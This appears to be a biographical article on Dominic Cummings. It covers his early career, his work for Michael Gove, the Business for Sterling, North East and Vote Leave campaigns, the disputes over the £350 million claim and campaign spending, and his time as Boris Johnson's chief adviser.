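# The career of Dominic Cummings, from Oxford history to Number 10 and after

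## From Oxford to the Department for Education, 1994–2014

Dominic Cummings (born in Durham, 25 November 1971) is a British political strategist. He directed Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum, and was chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in 2019 and 2020. He has spent most of his career working for Conservative politicians or on referendums, though he says he has never belonged to a party. He has also written at great length about why he thinks British government fails. The BBC's *Dominic Cummings and the battle for Downing Street* presents him as a rarity in British politics, a widely read thinker who believes that only attacks on established institutions bring lasting change.

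His main posts, in order:

- 1994–1997: business ventures in Russia.
- 1999–2002: campaign director of Business for Sterling, which opposed British membership of the euro.
- 2002 (eight months from January): director of strategy to Iain Duncan Smith, the Conservative leader.
- December 2003–March 2005: director of the New Frontiers Foundation, a think tank. In 2004 he also worked on the campaign against a regional assembly in north-east England.
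- Late 2007–2010: aide to Michael Gove, then in opposition.
- February 2011–January 2014: special adviser to Gove at the Department for Education.
- October 2015–June 2016: campaign director of Vote Leave.
- Until September 2018: adviser to Babylon Health, a digital health company, on communications and senior recruitment.
- 24 July 2019–13 November 2020: chief adviser to the prime minister.
- Since then: no official post. He writes a newsletter, in which Cummings (2026), in *People, Ideas, Machines XVI*, was still drawing lessons for Britain from Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore in May of that year.

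Cummings was a special adviser at the Department for Education and again in Number 10, and much of the argument about his methods is about what that role allows. Special advisers are political appointees whom ministers choose personally, with the prime minister's approval, and the state pays them. Unlike permanent civil servants, they do not have to be impartial between parties. They can help to make policy, brief journalists and pass on the minister's instructions, but under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 they may not authorise public spending, exercise legal powers or manage permanent officials.

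Advisers cannot sack permanent officials either. The service decides that itself, through the permanent secretary, the most senior official in each department. An adviser who wants an official gone has to get the minister to complain to the permanent secretary, who can then move the official. Advisers have far less protection. The prime minister can end their appointment at any time, and they lose their jobs when their minister does.

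### Oxford, Russia and a first job in Westminster

Cummings studied Ancient and Modern History at Exeter College, Oxford, where the historian Norman Stone taught him. He graduated in 1994 with a First, the highest class of degree. In *Dominic Cummings*, a New Statesman profile, Lambert (2019) quotes a former tutor who remembered long discussions with a student "fizzing with ideas" and unpersuaded by conventional views. The tutor also compared him to Robespierre, as "someone determined to bring down things that don't work".

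Cummings moved to Russia after graduating and stayed until 1997, sharing a flat for a time with Liam Halligan, later a pro-Brexit economist. He joined a group that hoped to run an airline between Samara, a city on the Volga, and Vienna. George Parker of the Financial Times called the venture "spectacularly unsuccessful". But Cummings wrote in 2014 that he had learned more from small companies in England and Russia than from politics about how organisations behave when nobody can see clearly what is going on.

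These years became a political issue in November 2019, when he was working in Number 10. An unnamed whistleblower raised questions about his dealings in Russia, and the Sunday Times reported that Whitehall was keeping certain government business from him. Little about his time there has been publicly established beyond the dates, the flat and the airline. No evidence emerged that he had worked for the Russian state or had improper contacts there.

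Back in Britain he rose to prominence at Business for Sterling. In January 2002 Duncan Smith, the new leader of a Conservative Party that Tony Blair had twice beaten heavily, made him director of strategy at the age of 30. His task was to modernise the party, but he was gone within eight months. By his own account he left in frustration because Duncan Smith, whom he called "incompetent", would take only half-measures. Lambert says that Cummings had made too many enemies, and both accounts may be true. When David Davis, a defeated rival for the leadership, went on holiday to Florida that summer, Cummings got him removed as party chairman. Gove, then a journalist at the Times, applauded the removal in print and advised Duncan Smith to learn from Al Capone.

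### The New Frontiers Foundation

Cummings next tried to change the Conservatives' thinking from outside. In December 2003 he and James Frayne founded the New Frontiers Foundation, borrowing the name from John F. Kennedy, and they ran it for fifteen months. Lambert (2020), in *What Dominic Cummings was thinking in 2004*, reviewed its papers and found a good deal of conventional free-market argument. Cummings wanted significant tax cuts, lower trade barriers and an exemption for small businesses from most regulation. In support, he pointed out that earnings were more than seven times higher in the least regulated, most open countries than in the most interventionist ones. That proves little, since rich and poor countries differ in many other ways. Free-market economics was also the part of his outlook that lasted least well. By the 2016 referendum he was insisting that his campaign was not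 about a smaller state.

The foundation also called for civil service reform and for a body to fund high-risk scientific projects, an idea that returned years later as the research agency ARIA. Cummings thought that a political leader needed a small, disciplined unit to work out a message and choose about half a dozen policies to support it. He described the EU as corrupt, undemocratic and in decline, but he was not yet arguing for exit and hoped to bring about a referendum on a "transformed relationship" with it. He wrote that Britain's larger purpose should be to become the "school of the world", adapting Pericles' description of Athens as the school of Greece.

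The foundation's blog attacked the BBC most fiercely. Stubley (2020), in *Dominic Cummings' think tank called for 'end of BBC in current form'*, traced the posts through an internet archive. One from July 2004 urged the right to aim for the end of the BBC in its existing form. Another, dated 17 September 2004, recommended undermining the BBC's credibility, creating an equivalent of Fox News and lifting the ban on political advertising on television. By January 2005 the blog was calling the BBC a "mortal enemy" of the Conservative Party. Stubley describes the author of the September post as unidentified, so the wording may not be Cummings's, although he ran the organisation that published it.

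There is little record of the next two years. He moved to his father's farm in County Durham, and in 2006 he ran the Spectator's website, where he republished a Danish cartoon of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban, which stayed up until the magazine's publisher intervened. By April 2007 he was listing his occupation as "author" on company documents.

### Working for Michael Gove

In 2004 Cummings wrote that politicians should not be trusted with anything as important as education and should stop controlling how schools are run. Lambert objects that managing any large public system is bound to be political. Cummings's next job rather supports Lambert's point, because it consisted of using a minister's power to take schools out of other people's control.

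Sources disagree about when Cummings's job with Gove began, mainly because its status kept changing. He started in late 2007, when Gove was shadow education secretary, the opposition's spokesman on schools. People often call him a special adviser from that date, but by law only ministers have special advisers. He earned Gove's lasting gratitude in May 2009, when newspapers exposed MPs' expenses claims, including £7,000 that Gove had claimed for redecorating a house. According to Lambert, Gove believed he survived because Cummings had worked out how he could avoid resigning. From June 2009 Cummings also volunteered for the New Schools Network, a charity advising people who wanted to open schools.

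Gove became education secretary in David Cameron's coalition government in May 2010. Andy Coulson, Cameron's head of communications, blocked Cummings from following him into the department because he expected Cummings not to take orders from Number 10. Cummings had no official position for about nine months, though he came into the office occasionally, and the New Schools Network paid him as a freelancer from July to December. During this period, Gove looked likely to have to resign because the department had repeatedly published wrong lists of the school building projects it was scrapping. Cummings rescued him again by coming in and producing a correct list; a member of the department told Lambert that he "banged heads together". Coulson resigned in January 2011 because of the phone-hacking scandal at his old newspaper, the News of the World. Cummings says his first day at the department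 was that month, but his official post began in February.

The schools programme was already under way. An academy is a state-funded school that a trust runs under contract with the department, outside local council control and free to depart from the national curriculum. A free school is a new academy, which parents, teachers or a charity may propose. The Academies Act, passed in July 2010, let a school's governors apply to convert it to an academy without the council's agreement. Gove and Cummings still needed the department to handle hundreds of conversions, and Cummings considered its officials error-prone and sometimes hostile.

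In an account published in 2014, he described this work as project management. He broke long-term goals into quarterly, monthly, weekly and daily steps, and checked that people were taking them. He and Gove also agreed to stop announcing anything new until they had the department under control. On his first morning, he recalled, officials came to him about every half hour to report another mistake. They had accidentally closed one institution because nobody had renewed a contract. He said the official code listed twelve tasks for special advisers, but not the work that took up most of his time.

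Lambert was told that one official who objected to a policy that mattered to Cummings was soon out of the department, and a co-worker spoke of an atmosphere of fear. Freedman, in *Dominic Cummings wanted to rewire the British state*, recalls that Cummings sent furious emails in capital letters so often that people at the department called them "Domograms". He attributes some of that anger to an exaggerated form of the usual irritation of people in government. Officials fought Cummings too. Steve Hilton, another of Cameron's advisers, told Lambert that the civil service tried to exclude Cummings and stop him seeing papers, and Cummings says that one official described himself as the immune system and Cummings as a "mutant virus".

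The law gave Cummings no authority over these people, but Gove had influence over their careers, and everyone knew that Gove would back him. By Cummings's count, all but one of the department's senior staff had changed between the early days and 2014, though he did not say how many he and Gove had pushed out. He also wrote that he had made many mistakes, and that capable junior officials had usually saved him from the consequences.

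Force of this kind did not work with the curriculum. Gove wanted school history to tell a connected national story based on names and dates. He took advice from historians, including Niall Ferguson and Simon Schama, but disliked their proposals and wrote his own version. Teachers and the main historical associations protested, and even a meeting of Tory historians told him that nobody could teach it. Cummings then visited the Cambridge historian Richard Evans, one of Gove's most persistent critics. He began by admitting, in cruder words, that they had made a mess of the curriculum, and the two men talked for more than an hour. Gove eventually withdrew the draft and introduced a broader programme, which Evans thought looked much like the one Gove had set out to replace.

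Evans has an obvious quarrel with Gove, but he fairly points out that Gove was prescribing a detailed national curriculum while encouraging schools to become academies, which did not have to follow it. Evans also reports that when he asked Cummings what it was like to work for Gove, Cummings replied that he spent most of his time putting out fires his boss had started. This fits poorly with the 2014 account, in which the department starts the fires and Gove learns of "his" announcements from the television. Who caused these episodes matters because Cummings later based a general theory of Whitehall on them.

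The academies programme looks like a real administrative achievement. England had about 200 academies in May 2010 and more than 3,000 by the time Cummings left. The benefit to pupils is much less clear. The economists Andrew Eyles, Stephen Machin and Sandra McNally studied primary schools that converted after 2010 and found no improvement in test results. Supporters of Gove's reforms point to PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in which England rose from 27th to 11th in mathematics between 2009 and 2022. But England's average score barely changed, and its ranking rose because other countries' scores fell. Keeping scores steady may be an achievement, but Gove also changed examinations and the curriculum in the same years, and the effects of these reforms cannot be separated using the rankings.

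One figure from the Cameron years was harsher about the politics, telling Lambert that Cummings had been "awful" at Education. This person said that academies and free schools should have been a flagship policy, but that hardly anyone in the country knew what they were; people knew only that the government was at war with the educational establishment.

Two complaints about his conduct had formal outcomes. In 2012 a senior civil servant received a £25,000 settlement in a bullying case against Cummings and another senior member of Gove's team, so no tribunal ruled on what had happened. The other complaint concerned private email, which can make official records harder to find when the public requests them under freedom of information law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, found a message in which Cummings said he would stop answering his departmental account and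 reply only to Gmail messages from people he knew. Cummings said he had been referring to the Conservative Party conference, not government business. The office said that using private accounts for official work should be "actively discouraged".

Relations with Number 10 had broken down by then. In February 2013 Cameron summoned Gove and Cummings to ask about @toryeducation, an anonymous Twitter account that had been attacking him. Someone who was a Number 10 official at the time told Lambert that Cummings was meek, praised the prime minister and thanked him for the opportunity to work at the department. Cummings announced his departure later that year and left in January 2014. That summer Cameron spoke in public of a "career psychopath", which journalists took to mean Cummings. Some of them reported that the two men had never met, which contradicts the official's account. Cameron moved Gove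 out of Education in July.

### The 2013 essay

Cummings wrote the 237-page paper "Some thoughts on education and political priorities" in August 2013, while still in his post. The Guardian published it in October, through what an academic blogging at the University of Bath called an "engineered leak". The paper mainly argues that the people who run modern states are not equipped to do so, and is much less about schools than its title suggests.

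The introduction, which the blog Isegoria reproduces at length, begins by arguing that most systems that matter, such as economies, cultures and minds, consist of many parts that react to one another, so small causes can have large effects and prediction is hard. Science and markets have given some societies partial ways of coping, but political leaders have fallen behind. Cummings writes that tribal chiefs understood bows, horses and crops, whereas today's leaders generally do not understand the equivalents their own societies depend on. Fewer than 10 per cent of people in England leave school with formal training in basics such as exponential functions and conditional probability, and hardly any of those with a deeper grounding go on to hold power. One of his favourite examples is a survey in which about 60 per cent of MPs could not give the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses,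 which is one in four.

He thinks this is dangerous as well as embarrassing. Technology keeps increasing the damage people can do, while an evolved urge to hold one's own group together and dominate others still drives politics. If that continues, he writes, it "could kill billions".

As a remedy, he proposes what the physicist Murray Gell-Mann called an "Odyssean" education, aimed mainly at people between 15 and 25. It would combine mathematics and natural science with the social sciences and the humanities, and add training in running complex projects. It is meant to produce synthesisers, people with a crude but usable grasp of how the largest problems connect. He argues that universities should offer alternatives to Oxford's degree in philosophy, politics and economics, the usual preparation for British politicians, and names his own subject, Ancient and Modern History, as one of them.

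The programme covers seven fields, from mathematics and energy to political economy and avoiding catastrophes. Under the last, he asks for new civil service systems and a British version of DARPA, the American defence agency that funds speculative research. He also repeats, almost unchanged, the 2004 ambition to make Britain the "school of the world".

Computing appears throughout the plan. Cummings proposes that students learn to code and to use agent-based models, which simulate many simple actors interacting to see what emerges. Quantum computation comes under physics, and artificial intelligence comes under a field called "Mind and machine", which aims to model the mind quantitatively and apply machine intelligence. In the introduction, at least, Cummings treats artificial intelligence as something future leaders should understand and use, and his warnings about catastrophe concern technology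 in general.

Some of the press coverage got the argument wrong. Channel 4 (2013) reported that he called British education "between awful and mediocre", but he had applied those words to the education of the majority "even in rich countries". Evans says he believes that education has little effect and that genes decide people's character and abilities. Cummings does say that heritable differences help to create gaps in wealth and power that education cannot eliminate, but in the same passage he says that large improvements in education are easier to achieve than solutions to many other big problems, and would help to solve them.

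Bald (2013), in *The impulsiveness of Dominic Cummings* on the website ConservativeHome, made a better criticism of the essay's form, writing that it read like an answer to the instruction "Write down everything you know". The introduction partly supports this. Cummings asks for leaders who can simplify and focus, then sets them goals that include cheap energy everywhere, the opening of space and the solution of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. He doesn't say in what order a government might attempt them. Freedman (2022), who had worked closely with him from 2009 to 2013, still thought the ideas worth engaging with, but found a fundamental flaw in the worldview behind them, as he wrote in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong*.

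## How he ran referendum campaigns, 1999–2016

Cummings developed the method he used at Vote Leave in two earlier campaigns, one against joining the euro and one against a regional assembly in north-east England. He tried to find out what voters already thought, turned it into a short message about control or money, and stopped his allies from changing it. The fullest account of his reasoning is his own *How the Brexit referendum was won* (Cummings, 2017), which discusses all three campaigns at length. He had kept no diary, admitted to a "lousy memory", and warned that people take winners' explanations too seriously.

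### Business for Sterling

Tony Blair's government supported joining the euro in principle and had promised a referendum first. Cummings campaigned against joining at Business for Sterling, alongside people from well outside business and the Conservative Party, including the Labour MP Frank Field and the musician Bob Geldof.

Such a coalition could agree about the currency but not about the EU. Cummings argued repeatedly with Eurosceptics who did not see the danger in letting Blair turn a vote on the euro into one on EU membership, which he was sure they would lose. Some voters in his focus groups still associated hostility to the EU with racism. His two slogans, "Europe yes, euro no" and "Keep the pound, keep control", therefore kept the questions separate.

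In June 2003 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain had not met the government's economic tests for joining the euro, and Blair never called the referendum. The campaign may have helped to put Blair off, but Brown's own reluctance could be enough to explain the decision. Westlake traces how politicians turned the promise of a euro referendum into promises of votes on later EU treaties, and eventually into the in-or-out vote of 2016.

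### The North East assembly

In November 2004 the government held a postal referendum on whether the North East should have an elected regional assembly. Cummings set up a campaign against the assembly, North East Says No, with his uncle and James Frayne, his partner at the New Frontiers Foundation. He describes the campaign as a training exercise for an EU referendum, which he then expected after the 2005 election.

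The campaign toured the region with a huge inflatable white elephant, a symbol of something expensive and useless. Its slogan was "politicians talk, we pay", and it argued that the money would be better spent on the health service. By Cummings's account, the campaign began behind, with almost no money and the whole regional establishment against it.

The No campaign won by 696,519 votes to 197,310, or 77.9 per cent to 22.1 per cent, on a turnout of just under 48 per cent. Cummings rounds this to 80–20. The assembly would have had few powers, so its supporters struggled to explain what anyone would gain. The wide margin suggests a duller campaign might have won too. Cummings himself says resentment of politicians was already growing and he exploited it. He also thinks Blair's side spent too much effort on gathering important supporters and too little on its message, and that Cameron made the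 same mistake in 2016.

### Building Vote Leave

Cummings says he did not want the 2016 referendum. He would have preferred to wait for Cameron to go, get someone into Downing Street who cared about the problem, and then renegotiate. If that failed, he thought a government campaigning to leave could win with 60 to 70 per cent. In July 2017 the lawyer David Allen Green asked him on Twitter whether anything could make him wish that Leave had lost. "Lots!" he answered, adding that he had called the referendum a "dumb idea" beforehand and that there were other things to try first. He was criticising the decision to hold the vote when Cameron did, which is consistent with his account of what he thought at the time.

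About two weeks after the May 2015 election, a group of MPs, businessmen and campaigners asked Cummings to help build an organisation. One of them was Matthew Elliott, who had run the winning campaign against a new voting system in 2011 and became Vote Leave's chief executive. Cummings thought the odds were poor, but he believed a small chance of changing the whole political system was worth taking.

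In Cummings's research in 2014 and 2015, roughly a third of voters were keen to stay in the EU, and a similar share were set on leaving and had no fears for the economy. About a fifth disliked the EU and would have liked to leave, but feared for jobs and living standards. The campaign was aimed mainly at that fifth. Cummings thought Westminster was wrong to place these voters in a moderate "centre ground", when many of them wanted both tougher criminal sentences than most Conservative MPs did and higher taxes on the rich than Labour's leaders did. He once discussed immigration for twenty minutes with a group he thought were Conservative voters, then learned that the research company had sent him Labour voters.

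Cummings developed "Take back control" from "Keep control", the best phrase he could find during the euro campaign. He tried variations on it, and thought "back" helped because people hate losing things. He says all he did was listen, though admirers treat the slogan as a stroke of genius.

The phrase covered immigration as well as money and law. Vote Leave told voters that countries such as Turkey would join the EU and that British voters would have no say. This was seriously misleading, because Turkey had been negotiating since 2005 and was not close to joining, and every existing member, including Britain, could veto its entry. Cummings knew about the veto, since he writes that the Remain side should have promised, long before the campaign began, to use it. He thought that by the time Vote Leave raised Turkey, nobody would have believed such a promise.

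### Farage, designation and the January coup

Cummings wanted to keep Nigel Farage, the leader of the UK Independence Party (UKIP) and the best-known opponent of the EU, off television. In his research, many middle-class voters wanted to leave the EU but did not want to be on Farage's side. Farage replied that there was "absolutely no statistical evidence" that he put voters off. Vote Leave used Boris Johnson's appearances as leverage with the BBC to keep Farage out of its programmes. When ITV chose Farage anyway, Vote Leave threatened it with "consequences" if the campaign's people ended up in government.

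The two camps also competed for official status. The Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign spending, could designate one lead campaign on each side. A designated campaign could spend £7 million, ten times the limit for other registered campaigners, and got television broadcasts, a free mailing to voters and a public grant. Farage backed a rival bid by Grassroots Out, and some people inside Vote Leave wanted to merge with his allies at another group, Leave.EU.

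Cummings nearly lost his job over the quarrel. According to the journalist Shipman, Vote Leave's board tried to sideline him in the last week of January 2016, encouraged by the Conservative MP Bernard Jenkin. Senior staff stood by Cummings, and the MP Steve Baker, who often disagreed with him, refused to join the attempt. Cummings and Elliott gave up their seats on the board in February but went on running the campaign. Vote Leave won designation as the official Leave campaign on 13 April. By Cummings's account, some board members tried again five weeks before the referendum, hoping to have Farage front the campaign and to replace the message about money with one about global trade.

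Cummings is certain that a single campaign would have lost 60–40. That is a guess, although his reason for keeping Farage away from the undecided fifth is sensible. Farage, campaigning separately, may also have brought out people whom Vote Leave could not have reached.

Cummings dealt with his own side partly by deceiving it. He set up what he calls "Potemkin committees" to keep MPs occupied while a small team did the work. He hid the digital operation from the board, and he tricked some of its members about the finances to send a mailing to 10 million people. The board was entitled to know about both because it was legally responsible for the campaign.

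### Holding the money back

Cummings hired physicists instead of a big advertising agency and put about 98 per cent of the marketing budget into digital advertising, though supporters kept asking when they could discuss the posters. He reasoned that adverts work better the closer people see them to making their decision, so the team tested different adverts, held back most of the budget, and spent it at the very end on those that had done best. The team called this plan "Waterloo". Cummings counts nearly a billion targeted digital adverts (which must mean showings, not separate designs), about 125 million leaflets and 12,000 active volunteers.

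Television was harder to control, because broadcasters let the government set the agenda and prominent Leavers would not keep to the campaign's message. New immigration figures on 26 May helped. From 29 May, Vote Leave presented Johnson and Gove as an "alternative government", knowing that journalists would cover a story about the Conservative leadership. For ten days, coverage of that story also included the campaign's promises on immigration, fuel tax and the health service.

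### The £350 million claim

One Vote Leave poster read "Let's give our NHS the £350 million the EU takes every week". Official figures for 2014, the latest full year available during the campaign, show where the number came from. Dilnot (2016) enclosed the detailed table with his *Letter from Sir Andrew Dilnot to Bernard Jenkin MP*. The weekly amounts here are the annual amounts divided by 52.

| 2014 | £ million a year | £ million a week |
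|---|---|---|
| Gross contribution | 19,107 | 367 |
| After the rebate of £4,416 million | 14,691 | 283 |
| After a further £4,819 million credited to Britain | 9,872 | 190 |

The rebate was a discount that Margaret Thatcher negotiated in 1984. The government deducted it before paying, so the full gross amount never left the country, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2019). Most of the remaining credits were payments to farmers and poorer regions. The £190 million figure still leaves out EU money, such as research grants, that went directly to bodies outside the public sector.

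The UK Statistics Authority (2016), the official watchdog, decided on 21 April that the claim was potentially misleading. Cummings wrote to its chair, Sir Andrew Dilnot, to dispute this, and wrote again in May. Dilnot (2016) replied on 27 May in *Letter from Sir Andrew Dilnot to Dominic Cummings*, repeating that £19.1 billion was "not an amount of money that the UK pays". The same day, the Authority dropped the word "potentially" and said that presenting a gross figure as a net one was misleading and undermined trust in official statistics. Vote Leave kept making the claim. When Johnson revived the number in September 2017, the next chair, Norgrove (2017), described his use of it in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to Foreign Secretary* as "a clear misuse of official statistics".

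A Vote Leave spokesman told City AM at the time, in *EU referendum*, that £350 million was the total debit in the official accounts. Cummings later defended the number more frankly, saying that there is no single definitive figure, that the Treasury's gross figure was slightly above £350 million, and that roughly half came back, some of it for absurd purposes such as subsidies to rich landowners. He also says the campaign sometimes used the words "we send the EU £350m" to provoke people into an argument. Every correction reminded voters that Britain paid the EU a great deal of money, and Cummings says the provocation worked much better than he expected.

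Part of this defence holds up. The EU set the rules for the money it paid to British farmers and regions, so someone who wanted Britain to choose its own priorities could reasonably count those payments as outside British control. But the rebate, which accounts for £85 million a week, was never outside British control. Leave-supporting ministers also promised in June to maintain the EU's payments to British recipients until 2020, so that money was not available for hospitals either. Vote Leave specifically pledged an extra £100 million a week for the health service, which the net contribution could have covered. Cummings could have made an honest version of the argument, but he chose the version that would provoke a row.

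He denies that the health pledge was cynical. He says that on the morning after the vote he urged Johnson to announce the £100 million on his first day as prime minister, and that both Johnson and Gove agreed.

### Did the campaign decide the result?

On 23 June 2016 Leave won by 51.9 per cent to 48.1 per cent, a majority of 1,269,501 votes. Remain would have won if about 635,000 Leave voters had switched sides. Cummings puts the number at 600,000, just over 1 per cent of registered voters.

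Cummings rejects any single explanation for Leave's victory, including the popular one that people left behind by the economy took their revenge. If discontent had been enough, he argues, Leave would have won by much more, because millions of discontented people voted Remain out of fear. In his account, immigration, the 2008 financial crisis and the euro crisis made the contest winnable, Vote Leave exploited them, and Cameron and George Osborne, the chancellor, made bad mistakes. He thinks Remain would very probably have won if any of these had been missing. He also thinks Remain would very probably have won without the £350 million argument, citing his private research and the closeness of the result. Andrew Cooper, the Remain campaign's director of strategy, also said that the argument's power "can't be overstated".

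In a vote this close, many other factors pass the same test. Shipman notes that Conservative MPs got the question changed from Yes/No to Leave/Remain, which polls suggested might have been worth four points to Leave, about the final margin. Remainers calculated that Cameron's refusal to let 16- and 17-year-olds vote lost them 650,000 votes. The economist Thiemo Fetzer found in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) that support for UKIP rose in areas and among individuals hit by welfare cuts after 2010, and concluded that Remain could have won without the cuts. The £350 million claim may have been necessary in Cummings's sense but still have mattered less than any of these.

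It is unclear how much opinion moved. Cummings points to polling averages that had Remain ahead in late 2015 and early 2016, and to a private series in which the share strongly favouring exit rose by 11 points. The political scientists Harold Clarke, Matthew Goodwin and Paul Whiteley argued in *Leave Was Always in the Lead* (2016) that Leave had always been ahead, once one corrects for differences between telephone and online polls. Cummings dismisses their statistics, but if they are right, the campaign kept Leave's existing lead rather than overturning Remain's.

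Research on campaigns in general gives him some support. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated from 49 American field experiments that campaign contact had no effect, on average, on people's choice of candidate. They did find effects in votes on single issues, where people have no party label to guide them, and found that early persuasion faded before polling day. Both results are consistent with saving a referendum campaign's money for the end. They don't show that Vote Leave's adverts persuaded 635,000 people, and nobody tested the adverts' effect by withholding them from part of the country.

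Causes going back a decade or more probably got Leave close to half the vote, and the campaign, along with several other things, could have supplied the rest. Bush (2019), in *What Dominic Cummings gets wrong about history*, doubts that dwelling on how easily events might have gone the other way is very useful. Prospect's *The transition has ended* (2021) argued that a Remain victory would not have lasted long. If so, the campaign mattered more to the date of Britain's exit than to whether it eventually happened.

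### The spending case

Vote Leave saved its money for the last days of the campaign, so it reached its legal spending limit then. In July 2018 the Electoral Commission found that it had exceeded the £7 million limit by almost £500,000. According to the BBC News article *Brexit*, Vote Leave had paid £675,315 through BeLeave, a youth group founded by a student, Darren Grimes. The money went to AggregateIQ, a Canadian data firm that Vote Leave was also using. Campaigns could lawfully give money to one another, but if they worked to a common plan, the spending counted towards the lead campaign's limit. The Commission found "significant evidence" that Vote Leave and BeLeave had worked to a common plan.

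The Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000, of which £20,000 was for failing to hand over documents on time and the rest was for overspending, an inaccurate return and missing invoices. It fined Grimes £20,000 and referred him and David Halsall, the official responsible for Vote Leave's accounts, to the police. It did not fine Cummings. Vote Leave called the report "wholly inaccurate" and politically motivated, and said the Commission had approved the donation.

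The litigation that followed gave both sides something to quote:

- In 2018 the High Court ruled, in a case that the Good Law Project brought, that the Commission had misread the law when it first decided not to investigate the payments. The Court of Appeal later set that ruling aside.
- On 29 March 2019 Vote Leave dropped its appeal against the fine, saying that it had run out of money. It paid in full.
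- In July 2019 Grimes won his own appeal, on a point about his formal relationship to BeLeave.
- In November 2019 the Court of Appeal, in *Vote Leave Ltd v The Electoral Commission* (2019), held that the Commission had been entitled to publish its report.
- In May 2020 the Metropolitan Police ended their investigation without charges.

Vote Leave's lawyer suggested to the Court of Appeal that the Grimes and Good Law Project rulings undermined the fine. Lord Justice Underhill thought that, as far as he could see, they did not, but he did not need to decide the point. The finding against Vote Leave therefore stands, although no court tested it in a full appeal. No one can know whether the extra money affected the result, or what effect the first £7 million had.

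Cummings has described knowingly taking a legal risk separate from the BeLeave payment. Before designation, Vote Leave had to commit money to activities that would fall within the official campaign, without knowing whether it would have the right to spend it. He could hold back and reduce the chance of winning, or go ahead and risk a finding that he had broken the law. He writes that he "obviously" went ahead, and that he hid the choice from some of the board.

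### Contempt of Parliament

Cummings had already clashed with the Commons Treasury Committee during the campaign. He gave evidence in April 2016, and the committee's report called his conduct and Elliott's "appalling". Hansard's *Thursday 7th June 2018* (2018) records an MP reading out that passage. In 2018 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which was investigating fake news, wanted him to answer other witnesses' allegations about Vote Leave. It invited him, then ordered him to attend. The House of Commons ordered him to agree to a date, but he still did not attend.

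BBC News, in *Vote Leave's Dominic Cummings 'in contempt of Parliament'*, reports that Cummings justified not giving evidence by saying that he could not make the dates, that the official investigations created legal complications, and that the committee was biased. He offered to give evidence if the MPs also took an oath to tell the truth. In the Commons, the Conservative MP George Eustice, who had supported Vote Leave, thought it reasonable for Cummings to wait until the Electoral Commission had finished. Damian Collins, the committee's chair, replied that it had questioned Arron Banks of Leave.EU without covering the matters under investigation, and could have done the same with Cummings.

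The Privileges Committee, which deals with breaches of Parliament's rights, found that Cummings had supplied no evidence of a significant risk of prosecution and had committed contempt. Hansard's *Tuesday 2nd April 2019* (2019) records that MPs debated and passed a motion to admonish him that day. Collins told them that modern law gave Parliament no way to enforce its ancient powers over witnesses. Cummings received no other penalty, and less than four months later he was working in Number 10.

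## Chief adviser in Number 10, 2019–2020

Boris Johnson became prime minister on 24 July 2019 and brought Cummings into Number 10 the same day. Cummings told MPs in March 2021 that he had agreed to take the job only if Johnson was serious about leaving the EU and would double the science budget, create an agency for high-risk research, and back him in changing how Whitehall worked. His title was chief adviser, but he did much of a chief of staff's job.

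### Leaving the EU without a majority

Johnson inherited a majority that disappeared within weeks. Britain was due to leave the EU on 31 October, MPs had rejected Theresa May's withdrawal agreement three times, and most of them opposed leaving without a deal. Cummings wanted to deny them time to prevent a no-deal exit. On 15 August Nikki da Costa, who handled Number 10's dealings with Parliament, sent Johnson a memo, copied to Cummings, recommending prorogation. The Queen approved the prorogation on 28 August. Parliament would close for five weeks, until 14 October. The government said it needed to prepare a new legislative programme.

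MPs took control of the Commons timetable on 3 September, before prorogation began, and by 9 September they had passed the Benn Act, named after the Labour MP Hilary Benn. It required Johnson to ask the EU for a delay until 31 January 2020 unless MPs had approved either a deal or a no-deal exit by 19 October. Johnson expelled 21 Conservative MPs from the parliamentary party for helping. Opponents of no deal had already been planning something of this kind, but the coming prorogation gave them a deadline and probably some extra votes.

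The courts then overturned the prorogation. Scottish appeal judges ruled that its real purpose was to obstruct Parliament. On 24 September the Supreme Court's eleven justices unanimously held it unlawful because it had stopped Parliament from doing its constitutional work without adequate justification. They did not rule on Johnson's motive. The prorogation was much longer than the four to six days normally needed to prepare a legislative programme. The ruling meant that Parliament had never legally been prorogued, and MPs returned the next day.

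Number 10 was looking for ways round the Benn Act. Journalists reported that officials and advisers had discussed sending the EU a second letter contradicting the request for a delay, and persuading a friendly member state to veto it. John Major, the former prime minister, warned that ministers might try to suspend the Act by an Order in Council, which does not need a vote of MPs. In early October the Spectator printed a message from an anonymous source in Number 10, whom many journalists took to be Cummings. The source threatened that countries supporting a delay would go to the back of the queue for future cooperation. By then, government lawyers had promised a Scottish court that Johnson would obey the Act. On 19 October he sent the request unsigned, with another letter arguing against it, and the EU granted the delay.

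Johnson had reached a new agreement with the EU two days earlier by accepting customs checks between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. Cummings wrote on Twitter in October 2021 that he had always intended to get Johnson to drop the parts of it they disliked after beating Labour. If so, he treated an international agreement as an obstacle, much as he had treated Vote Leave's board.

At the end of October the opposition parties agreed to an election. Isaac Levido, an Australian strategist, ran the Conservative campaign day to day. Cummings had to give up his government post temporarily, as special advisers usually do during elections, though he briefly returned to help with the response to flooding. The Conservatives won 365 seats and a majority of 80 on 12 December, and Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020.

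Nearly every parliamentary and legal manoeuvre of the autumn had failed in its immediate aim, but the failures let Johnson campaign against a Parliament that was blocking the referendum result. Cummings deserves some credit for seeing how useful that would be. He was also lucky that Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, was very unpopular and that Nigel Farage withdrew his new party's candidates from the seats the Conservatives already held.

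### Rebuilding the prime minister's office

Cummings began taking control of ministers' advisers before the election. In August 2019 he dismissed Sonia Khan, a special adviser to the chancellor, Sajid Javid, without telling Javid. He reportedly believed that she had been dishonest about her contact with her previous boss, Philip Hammond, who opposed leaving the EU without a deal. An armed police officer escorted her out of Downing Street. New contracts in September made the prime minister's chief of staff, as well as the minister, responsible for disciplining advisers. It was unclear whether Cummings himself could use the prime minister's power to dismiss them. Khan claimed unfair dismissal and settled for a five-figure sum in November 2020, a few weeks before Cummings was due to give evidence.

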